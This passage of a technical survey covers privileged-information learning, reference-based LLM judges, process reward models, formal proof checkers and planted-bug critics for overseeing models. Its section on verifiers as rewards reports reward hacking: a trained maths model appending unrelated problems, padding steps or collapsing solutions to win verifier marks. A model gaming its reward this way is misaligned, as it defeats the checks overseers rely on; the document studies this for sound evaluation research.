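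Their second theorem describes another cost. Suppose the teacher gets only some of the hidden features, k of them, which account for a variance of s. The student's error in w is then, leaving out a small cross term,

d(σ² + ‖v‖² − s)/(n − d − k − 1) + ds/(n + m − d − 1)

Each extra feature may raise s, which helps, but it also raises k, because the teacher must estimate one more weight from the same n labels. In the earlier example, suppose one hidden feature accounts for 8.9 of the hidden variance and 40 others share the remaining 0.1. The student's error is about 0.21 if the teacher uses only the strong feature and about 0.30 if it uses all 41, even though the full set predicts y better. With a hundred times as many cases of each kind, the teacher with all 41 features would be the better choice.

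### The case against

Provodin and colleagues doubt that privileged information caused the gains that researchers have reported, partly on theoretical grounds. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, gave conditions under which z makes learning much faster. One condition is that the hidden features alone are enough to express the best classifier, which Yang and colleagues call a strong assumption. Lopez-Paz and colleagues assume that the teacher learns at the fast rate, and argue only informally that the student learns faster from the teacher than from labels. Provodin and colleagues reject such assumptions and conclude that theory gives little reason to expect a benefit.

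Provodin and colleagues also repeated earlier kinds of experiment with extra controls. The apparent gains disappeared when they trained the models for longer, gave them more data, and replaced z with zeros. In the 2025 journal version, they attribute many such gains to oddities in the datasets or to changes in the model's design introduced along with z. They then tried the leading methods on four real datasets from different fields and found no effective transfer of knowledge from z.

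Some of these controls are more informative than others. A gain that disappears with more data doesn't count against SVM+, which was meant to need fewer examples. If the gain disappears when both models train for longer on the same data, the ordinary model had not finished learning. Replacing z with zeros is the most direct test, because if the method still beats ordinary training, z can't be the reason.

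The ranking experiments already include a close equivalent of that test. Yang and colleagues compared their method with a teacher that received zeros in place of z, and so had only x to work with. The teacher with z produced a better student on all three public collections. But these experiments were more favourable to the method than many practical problems are, because they had plenty of unlabelled cases, which the method needs according to the linear theory, and used hidden features that the researchers had chosen for their strong link to the label.

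### Explaining away bad labels

The sceptics' other main target is a family of methods in which a model with z and a model without it share most of their weights. Collier and colleagues developed one such method, TRAM, for labels from annotators of uneven reliability. In TRAM, z describes the annotator rather than the case: who she is, how quickly she answered and how many examples she had labelled before.

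TRAM uses one network with a shared body, which processes x, and two outputs. The first output uses the body's result and z, and the second uses only the body's result. Only the first output's errors adjust the body. The second output learns to predict from the body's result, and the developer deploys this output.

If an annotator answers at random, the output with z can learn to ignore her labels, so the body doesn't have to change to fit them. Collier and colleagues simulated this with annotators who gave random answers 30% of the time. A simple classifier built on the resulting body agreed with the ideal classifier in 96.7% of cases, compared with 91.0% for a body trained without z.

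The gains on real images were smaller. On a set of photographs where about a fifth of the training labels were wrong, accuracy rose from 67.0% without z to 70.1% with TRAM. But distillation without z also reached 70.1%, and distillation from a teacher with z reached 70.2%. On a larger image collection, the two kinds of distillation scored 72.6% and 72.7%, respectively. These results support Provodin and colleagues, since nearly all of the benefit came from distillation rather than from z. Combining distillation with TRAM did better, at 71.8% on the first set and 73.8% on the second, although that changes the model's design as well as its information.

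Collier and colleagues have some evidence that z itself mattered. The output with z was less confident about labels from less reliable annotators, even though nobody had marked those annotators as less reliable. Removing one of the features in z reduced the gain, and so did using a smaller network. The second result fits the explanation, because a network too small to memorise bad labels needs less help ignoring them.

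In another of their tests, on detecting abusive comments on news sites, z listed the groups each comment mentioned, such as women or Christians. Although z contained no facts that were missing from the comment, x, average accuracy rose from 97.8% to 98.2%. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such a z could help. Summary statistics that a program computes from data the model already has add no information, but they can lower the error that a fixed architecture can reach. The analysis assumes that the student can learn to match the teacher's predictions from x.

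### How much hidden information is too much

Even in theory, a richer z can weaken the case for using it. Sharoni and Sabato study a simplified relative of SVM+ in which z determines which examples training ignores. Training chooses one rule for classifying x and another for reading z, and it counts an example as a loss if the first rule gets it wrong or the second ignores it. With many possible rules for reading z, training can find one that by chance ignores the examples the classifier gets wrong.

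The *VC dimension* of a set of rules measures its richness. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. If D is the VC dimension of the rules on x and D* is that of the rules on z, the worst-case error guarantee can be better than that of ordinary training only if D* is at most about 2.25 × D. Sharoni and Sabato found a case in which two sets of dimension 1 combine to give 3, contradicting Pechyony and Vapnik's earlier claim that the dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the two.

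This result compares guarantees, so z may still help in a particular case that breaks the limit. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that z could also make training computationally easier, which their analysis doesn't cover. But an overseer's web pages and execution logs can contain far more information than the evaluator's input, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they will help unless the developer restricts training to simple ways of reading them.

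Bokov and colleagues offer a way to estimate the potential value of z from the training data. The developer starts with a range of candidate predictors, weighted by how plausible they seem before training, and calculates

F = the average, over all candidates, of exp(−k × training error)

where k sets how heavily errors count. She does this once for candidates that use x alone and once for candidates that use x and z. If log F is higher with z, the improvement in fit outweighs the cost of the added complexity, and a predictor that keeps z has the better error guarantee. A predictor that must give up z has to pass a stricter test, which also charges for the accuracy it loses on the training data when z goes.

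In their first experiment, a model had to learn the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, and z recorded which cluster each point came from. As they varied the overlap, the change in log F had a correlation of 0.91 with the gain on new data. In the second, they corrupted the labels of points near a circular boundary, and z was a rough measurement of each point's distance from it. Training with z gave those points less weight and produced a more accurate classifier, much as Vapnik and Vashist had intended. The advantage shrank as the measurement became less reliable.

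In both experiments, z affected only how the model fitted its parameters, and the same parameters worked without it. Neither experiment tested a predictor that had learned to rely on z and then had to predict without it.

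## How much a judge loses without the answer key

Researchers can measure how much a judge depends on privileged information by having it grade the same answers with and without the reference answer. The judges in these comparisons are only prompted, not trained on an overseer's labels, so the results show the loss a trained evaluator would have to make up for, but not whether training can do it.

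### Taking a marking scheme apart

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects from Taiwanese national exams. Two relatively cheap models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times, using whatever guidance the exam boards had published. For most questions, this included an official answer and a list of criteria with points for each.

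Under these conditions, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Larger, more expensive judges gave nearly the same marks as cheap ones. More reasoning effort improved one model's own answers by 0.143 of full marks, but it changed the marks a judge gave by at most 0.006.

Lin measures agreement with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers:

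ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_judges + V_rest)

V_judges is the variance caused by some judges being more generous overall. V_rest covers everything else, such as one judge marking one answer unusually low. An ICC of 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

The ICC can fall because judges disagree more or because they score the answers closer together. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.20 between answers and 0.07 from all other causes. The ICC is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0049) = 0.89. If the standard deviation between answers fell to 0.09 and the judges disagreed as much as before, the ICC would drop to 0.62.

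Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions, and the same judges graded the answers again under each condition.

| What the judge had | ICC | Rise in average mark | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

(The last column is a median over the five questions on which the judges had clearly separated the answers.)

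Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to agreement. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement, raised the marks, and made the judge's reasoning effort matter again. One model's marks differed from those the panel gave with the full scheme by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

The loss varied by question. The answers stayed as far apart as before on a maths question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves, but the spread shrank to 30–36% of its original size on questions that a judge can only check against the key.

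No human marked any of these answers, so the ICC shows that the judges were consistent, but not that they were right. In Lin's two checks with known results, a blank answer sheet scored zero every time and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. The part of the experiment without the key had only 12 questions and a single round of grading, and three of those questions had no official answer to remove. It also reveals little about essays, which received almost identical marks whatever guidance the judges had.

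### Questions the judge can't answer itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, compared judges with human experts. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. GPT-4 had written the benchmark's 40 reference answers, and the researchers found that 15 of them were wrong or badly reasoned. Human annotators marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models then judged the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference.

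The paper reports agreement as Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and an expert each mark 60% of responses as correct, they will agree on 52% of all responses by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is 0.5.

The table separates the questions that each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

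| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions they couldn't answer, the judges without a reference agreed with the experts only a little more often than chance. A correct reference removed most of that deficit. Having the judge write its own reference first was no substitute, since on these questions its reference was wrong too. The figures for GPT-4o on questions it got wrong have a margin of about 0.14 either way, but the gain from the human reference is far larger than that. (GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 doesn't mean that it grades hard questions better than easy ones.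 The mix of right and wrong responses probably differs between the two groups, and kappa is sensitive to that mix.)

A weaker judge with the answer key can also beat a stronger one without it. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge responses better with a human-written reference answer than GPT-4o could judge the same responses without one.

To find out what made the references useful, they tried several kinds on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Averaged over the judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with the human reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that humans had confirmed as correct. A reference from an unrelated question gave 0.50, within the margin of error of the score with no reference, which shows that merely having a reference in the prompt doesn't explain the gain. This control resembles the zeros that Provodin and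 colleagues put in place of z. A subtly wrong reference gave 0.21, well below the score with no reference.

These results may somewhat overstate how much the key helps, because the annotators had the human-written references too. If a reference left out an acceptable answer, the annotator and the judge could both have marked that answer wrong, which would have counted as agreement.

### A stronger judge or a better-informed one

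If the gap comes from missing computation, a stronger judge should need the answer key less. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using general instruction-following, where many responses can be good. With or without a GPT-4o response as a reference, eleven judges picked the better response in pairs that people had already compared.

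Average accuracy was 72.3% with a standard reference-free prompt, 73.7% with the researchers' own reference-free prompt, and 79.1% with the reference. The weakest judge, Mistral 7B, improved from 61.2% with the better reference-free prompt to 69.6% with the reference. Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B got slightly worse. The strong judges may have gained little partly because the references, written by GPT-4o, were not much better than what those judges could have written. When Shi and colleagues gave frontier models human-edited references on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, all the models improved.

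Accuracy also depended on the judge's instructions. It was only 74.0% with an older prompt that showed the reference but gave little guidance on using it. The best prompt told the judge to check facts against the reference and to mark down material that went beyond it.

The difference carried over to models trained on the judges' choices. Shi and colleagues had a model write five responses to each of 60,000 instructions and judge them itself, then trained it to prefer its best response to its worst. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 67.5 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, when it had judged without references, and 73.1 when it had judged with them. Another language model scores the benchmark, so the gain may partly reflect a bias toward the style of the references.

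A stronger judge helps little when the deciding fact is in a document it wasn't given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost, although one gave a range per square foot. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it identified the error.

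Kumar and colleagues then ran three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, on a collection of claims with known labels. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. As one would expect, the judges did much worse without the source documents, scoring between 0.565 and 0.587, compared with 0.775 to 0.795 with them.

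### Keys that judges ignore

An answer key, or reference, helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges by replacing the correct reference with a wrong one of the same type. For a question about a goalkeeper, the new reference might name someone who never played football. Each judge had instructions to grade against the reference it was given, so it should have accepted an answer that matched the new reference and rejected one that matched the old reference. It saw one answer of each kind.

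On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the random replacements, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything. Across the judges, the largest losses came from rejecting answers that matched the replacement reference. When the replacement was the judge's own mistaken answer, accuracy hardly changed. The judges could evidently compare an answer with the reference, but often didn't when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training.

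Lee and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently do better, and changing the prompt helped little. Their results suggest, though, that some newer models are much less prone to the problem. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 percentage points. On the science questions, one Qwen model lost 49 points in its ordinary version but 14 in the version that reasons at length before answering.

A judge that ignored these references was factually right, since the replacements were false. But it might also ignore a true reference that contradicts its own answer, which is when the key is most useful. The results in *No Free Labels* are reassuring, because when GPT-4o was given the human-written answer, it agreed closely with the experts on questions it had got wrong. Those answers came with worked reasoning, while many of the replacements that Lee and colleagues used were absurd. With plausible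 replacements, GPT-4o's loss on the science questions was 22 points instead of 49.

### Keys that leave out correct answers

Even a judge that follows the key will make mistakes if the key is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 26 answers to factual questions. Human annotators judged these answers correct, but a dataset's reference-based labels marked them incorrect. Judges with only the references gave them average scores between 0.291 and 0.339 out of 1. Judges that also had facts retrieved for the question gave them average scores between 0.645 and 0.780.

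A judge working from references wrongly rejected far more answers than it wrongly accepted, 66 compared with 5 out of 624. Feng and colleagues had annotators check a fresh sample by looking up the facts without seeing the references. They estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked incorrect were correct, while only about 4% of those it marked correct were wrong. Matching the key is therefore strong evidence that a short factual answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. An evaluator trained on such labels could learn to reject correct answers that the key happened to omit.

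The problem is worse for tasks with many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct reference summary of a news article and asked them to find errors in another summary. With only the reference, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 they reached without it. Giving judges the original article improved their precision, the share of their complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference removed 82% of that improvement. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

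### Are judges too lenient without a key?

In Lin's experiment, the mean mark rose by 0.074 when the judges no longer had the official answers. Even a judge with no bias towards leniency will give some wrong answers higher marks without the key, because its best score for answers it cannot tell apart is the average of the marks they deserve. The official answers did lose a little, averaging 0.957 without the key. But this averaging would not change the overall mean, so the rise suggests that the judges also became more generous.

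*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar tendency in 12 judges that rated single responses to 5,000 prompts. Their scores clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses looking strong when a judge sees them alone. Some of those responses may have deserved high scores, so clustering by itself is weak evidence of error.

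In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical setting. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software, from three voice models. All three models scored higher when the judges couldn't see the correct call. For two of them, a paired test on the same responses put the chance of a shift this large at less than 1 in 1,000 if hiding the correct call had no effect.

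Laskar and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been too strict when they had the key, penalising small differences from the reference even when the call would have worked. This is plausible, because when Feng and colleagues gave judges references, the judges' errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. The gap between scores with and without the key doesn't show which scores are more accurate. That requires separate labels of correctness, which Laskar and colleagues did not collect for this comparison.

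*No Free Labels* has human labels, and it reports that judges passed more incorrect responses and failed more correct ones when they had no human-written reference. They were especially likely to pass incorrect responses they had written themselves, and this bias was largest when they had no reference or used one they had written.

A judge can also remain lenient when it has detailed guidance. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, a job that took human experts more than 18 hours on average. A judge's scores correlated with expert grades at 0.20 when it had a brief general guideline and at 0.62 when it had a detailed rubric. Even with the rubric, it consistently scored the agents' work higher than the experts did. The rubric helped far more here than the criteria did in Lin's exams, perhaps because Lin's judges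 could still compare most answers with an official one.

Whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh depends on what information it lacks. When Kumar and colleagues asked judges to list the faults in a text, access to the source increased the share of real faults they found by 32 percentage points, so judges without it were too lenient. Access to the text's requirements mainly reduced false reports of faults, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Judges without the requirements were therefore too harsh, because they reported things the writer hadn't been asked to avoid.

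These false complaints made work worse when a system acted on them. In an instruction-following test, a model's first drafts met 84% of the constraints, but its revisions met only 70% when the feedback came from a judge that had not seen the task. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much harm. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the constraints it had failed raised it to 90%.

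## Verifiers and critics trained from answer keys, proof checkers and planted errors

Without an answer key, prompted judges do little better than chance on questions they can't answer themselves. A developer might improve on that by using the key to label many worked solutions, then training a verifier to predict those labels from the solutions alone. Most research on this concerns process reward models for mathematics, which grade every step. An answer key may contain only the final answer, so the developer first has to derive a label for each step from whether the solution's final answer is correct.

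### From one answer to many labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) did this without human annotators. To label a step, a language model writes several continuations of the solution from that point, and a program counts how many reach the known answer:

q = (continuations that reach the known answer) / (all continuations)

The developer can train the verifier on q itself, called a soft label, or convert q to a right-or-wrong label, called a hard label. In early results, reinforcement learning with such a verifier raised a small model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones.

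Two other methods require fewer resources. One labels every step of a solution right or wrong according to whether its final answer is right. The other shows a language model the correct answer and asks it to mark the steps.

All three can go wrong on a simple problem. Four friends buy tickets at £12 each and share a £6 discount. How much does each pay? The answer is £10.50, and a model writes:

1. 4 × £12 = £46
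2. £46 − £6 = £42
3. £42 ÷ 4 = £10.50

The first two steps are wrong, but their errors cancel. Labelling every step by whether the final answer is correct marks all three steps right. A model given the answer may also mark them right, because £42 and £10.50 are the correct figures. Labelling a step by how often continuations from it reach the known answer also fails on step 2, because almost any continuation will divide £42 by 4 and get that answer.

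Step 1 is less certain. Most continuations will subtract £6 from £46 correctly and end at £10.00. Suppose one in ten reaches £10.50 anyway, by noticing the mistake or making another that cancels it. Under a common rule, a step counts as right if any of eight continuations reaches the correct answer. Step 1 then has a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of being counted as right.

A correct first step also has a 57% chance of passing if the problem is so hard that the model finishes it only one time in ten. Since q averages 0.1 in both cases, no threshold can separate the two steps. The count measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct.

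### Good at answers, poor at steps

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team compared verifiers trained on labels from different sources. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once using eight continuations per step and once by having a larger model mark the steps directly. They also trained verifiers on Math-Shepherd's data and on a smaller set with human labels.

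The verifiers were tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions that human experts had marked. The verifier must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and b its accuracy on solutions without one, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero. In a second test, each verifier chose among eight answers to the same problem.

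| Source of the step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Larger model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on human labels was best at finding errors, despite having the fewest examples, but the one trained on continuation labels was best at choosing answers. The answer-choosing test gives full credit for a right answer however the model reached it, so passing the ticket solution doesn't lower a verifier's score. The four verifiers differed little on that test, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any of them, at 66.2%.

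ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. Both figures are averages over the benchmark's four sources of problems.

Hard problems caused the opposite error. On grade-school problems, the verifier trained on Qwen's continuation labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On the hardest problems its F1 was lower (19.8 against 44.3), and it accepted only 54% of the solutions that had no error. This would be expected if the model writing the continuations often failed to finish from correct steps.

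Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only solutions for which the continuations and the larger model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a verifier trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the larger model's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained on a larger collection filtered the same way, reached an F1 of 73.5.

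### Letting the verifier doubt its labels

Another response is to accept that the labels are unreliable. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discarded Math-Shepherd's step labels and copied each solution's final result onto all its steps. This estimates the same quantity as counting continuations, but needs more solutions to do so. If an opening step appears in many solutions and 30% of them end correctly, its average label is 0.3, which is also what continuations from the same model would give on average.

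What makes the method work is an extra output. For each step, the verifier divides its probability among right, wrong and a *buffer* that stands for doubt. If the copied label is "right", training pushes this sum towards 1:

p(right) + β × p(buffer)

If the label is "wrong", p(wrong) replaces p(right). The verifier can therefore fit a doubtful label by putting probability on the buffer, without judging the step right or wrong. If β were always 1, the verifier could put all its probability on the buffer and learn nothing, so β is 1 with probability p(buffer) and 0 otherwise. The last step has no buffer and counts for more, because the final result is the best evidence about that step.

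The resulting verifier scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for one trained on Math-Shepherd's own step labels and 56.5 for one trained on human labels. In an experiment with 20% of the data, the score was 28.5 without the random β or the special treatment of the last step, and 49.1 with both. These scores may not be very stable, since training on 40% of the data gave only 41.7, but the 24-point gap over the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels is hard to attribute to chance. The method needs the answer key but no step labels.

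### Sixteen opinions or one answer

The developer may not need the answer key at all. *ScalePRM* compares labels made with the answer to labels made with more computation. The researchers had a model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems, then used a 32-billion-parameter model to check every step. In the main method, the checking model checks each solution 16 times without the answer, about a million checks in total, and the majority decides each step's label.

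They then trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier on each set of labels. One version gives only verdicts, and the other writes its reasons first. The table shows their F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| How the labels were made | Verdicts only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check, no answer | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Check with the answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
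| 16 checks, vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on every step scored higher than having the answer, by 1.1 points for one version and 2.5 for the other. The margins are small, but voting scored higher on all four parts of the benchmark in both versions.

The paper's explanation is *outcome anchoring*, the tendency of a labeller that knows the answer to pass flawed steps when the final answer is right and fail sound steps when it is wrong. The ticket problem shows how this could happen, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. The researchers marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with the step votes on 89% and with single checks on 76%. They don't report their agreement with the labels made with the answer, which would have been the direct test.

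The comparison also changes both access to the answer and the number of checks, since the labeller with the answer apparently checked each solution only once. With one check per solution, giving the labeller the answer improved the verifier by 2.5 and 3.4 points, so any harm from anchoring was smaller than the benefit of knowing the answer. Sixteen checks with the answer might have beaten everything in the table, but the researchers didn't try that.

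Unlike an answer key, a majority vote over repeated checks can make a labeller's consistent errors more likely, even though it reduces random ones. If each check is right 70% of the time and the checks err independently, a majority of 16 is right about 95% of the time, with ties split evenly. But if the model misunderstands a kind of step and each check is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 5% of the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

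A strong labeller also helped. When the researchers replaced it with a 14-billion-parameter model, no larger than the verifier, voting on every step gave a score of 65.1, 1.3 points below what the larger labeller achieved with the answer. The score was still 3.3 points above a single check by the same small model, so a verifier can learn something useful from a labeller of its own size that spends longer on each solution.

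### The verifiers as rewards

The researchers next used their verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model by reinforcement learning. As a baseline, they rewarded the model for matching the answer key. The first column of results gives the average score on six benchmarks, with one attempt per problem. Two of these have only 30 problems each, so the second column, which averages 16 attempts per problem, is more reliable.

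| Source of the reward | One attempt | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Answer key | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Verifier, verdicts only | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Verifier with reasons | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The verifier that writes its reasons was a better source of reward than the answer key. A reward for matching the key goes to any solution with the right final answer, including ones like the ticket solution, whereas a verifier that reads the steps can reject solutions like that one. That may explain the result, but the verdict-only verifier should then have done well too, and it was slightly worse than the key over 16 attempts. It had the higher ProcessBench score, 67.5 against 65.7, so a developer who chose between the two verifiers by that score would have picked the worse source of reward.

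These results depended on strict rules about the format of a solution. Without them, the maths model learned to attempt the assigned problem, then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The verifier gave such solutions full marks, while accuracy on the tests fell almost to zero. Comparing the answer with the key would have revealed this.

Rewarding individual steps let the model exploit the reward in other ways. When 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps marked correct, the model padded its solutions with trivial steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 later in training. When the formula divided the reward by the number of steps, the model put whole solutions into a single step.

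The researchers also tried replacing the answer key with the model's own most common answer out of 16. This worked as well as the key at first, but performance collapsed after 150 training steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting was safer for making training labels because the solutions were already written, and nothing rewarded their author for making the votes agree.

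### Labels from proof checkers

A proof checker can check a step without using the solution's final answer. FoVer, the method introduced in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses two such tools. Z3 checks whether a logical formula can be true, and Isabelle checks mathematical proofs.

Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and A, and the task is to decide whether C follows. A model answers yes and gives two steps:

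1. A is true, and if A then B. So B is true.
2. B is true, and if A then B. So C is true.

To check a step, Z3 searches for a case in which everything the step relies on is true and its conclusion is false. It finds no such case for step 1, but it finds one for step 2, with A and B true and C false, so it marks step 2 wrong. The final answer is still right, because C follows from a premise that step 2 should have used but didn't. Labeling each step by whether the final answer is right would have marked both steps correct.

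FoVer's training set has 40,000 steps labelled right or wrong, half of them wrong, from solutions that small models wrote in formal notation. FoVer trained two models on these labels and tested them on ProcessBench, whose solutions are in ordinary mathematical prose. AUROC, the chance that a verifier scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. The comparison is with the same models before training, so the gains show that training on formal notation transferred to prose, but not that these labels are better than labels from other sources.

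The gains were smaller when the verifiers chose among seven answers. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama verifier and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen one. On three reasoning tasks unlike anything in the training set, such as using a list of sightings to work out when someone was free, the Llama verifier raised the average from 74.0% to 80.0%. The Qwen verifier's gain of one point was not statistically significant.

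Kamoi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the form of the verifier's output, which is one of the same two verdicts whatever notation it reads. Earlier attempts to improve general reasoning by training models to write formal logic had mixed results, perhaps because the training also changed the models' style.

The verifier also learned the proof checker's formal standard of correctness. In one solution, a model rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step where the difference didn't matter. The untrained Llama model scored the step 1.00, and the FoVer version scored it 0.68. Most teachers would accept the rounding, but a proof checker never would.

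### A bound on the transfer

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain mathematically why verifiers trained this way work on other tasks. Their main theorem limits the verifier's expected error on new tasks:

error on new tasks ≤ error on training labels + Δ + D(1 + 2L) + complexity terms

Δ, the share of training steps that the formal tool labels wrongly, should be close to zero. L measures how sharply the verifier's score can change from one step to a similar one. The complexity terms are larger for more flexible verifiers and shrink as the number of labelled steps increases.

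D is the total variation distance between the distributions of steps in training and in use. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With a perfect tool, a training error of 0.02 and D = 0.3, the limit on the error is at least 0.32. With D near 1, the limit exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no information, because the error can never be more than 1.

Formal steps and English steps hardly overlap as text, so D is close to 1 in the very case FoVer is known for. To explain the transfer, a theory would need a measure that counts a formal step and its English version as similar. D also compares only how often each step occurs, not how people would label it. If Isabelle and a maths teacher would label a rounding step differently, no term in the bound reflects the difference. More training steps would not help with either problem, because they shrink only the complexity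 terms.

### Planting the errors

Most code has no formal proof to check, and people who review it often can't tell whether a critique is right or what it has missed. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors inserted bugs into code themselves, so they knew of at least one bug a critique should catch. Each contractor checked that an existing critic model missed the inserted bug at least once in three tries, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, which sees only the task and the code.

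Contractors agreed more often on how to rank critiques when they had a description of a planted bug than when the critiques were of ordinary code. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though this comparison used only automated tests.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The researchers roughly extrapolated that a model without CriticGPT's training would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many planted bugs.

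The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors could use the description of a planted bug to check whether a critique found it, but they had to judge the critique's other complaints without extra information. They agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it contained a false or trivial complaint, which fits this explanation. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more. Reviewers who edited the critic's draft found about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false complaints.

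Planted bugs were also more serious on average than natural ones and harder for people to find, and some kinds of natural error were rare among them. CriticGPT learned to leave many of those kinds out of its critiques. This second way of creating a blind spot requires no wrong labels. The contractors were right about every bug they planted, but training gave the critic little reward for mentioning the kinds they rarely planted.

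The training still carried over to some unfamiliar material. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which involved no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers rated such answers that poorly 6% of the time.

A program can plant errors more systematically than a person can. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start from a chain of reasoning that a symbolic prover has verified. They corrupt one step, for example by applying a rule backwards, and check that its new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. The prover then recalculates every later step as if the false conclusion were true, so a verifier can't find the error by looking for a later contradiction.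 Chi and Wang then translate the correct and corrupted versions into ordinary language, using the same names and background for both.

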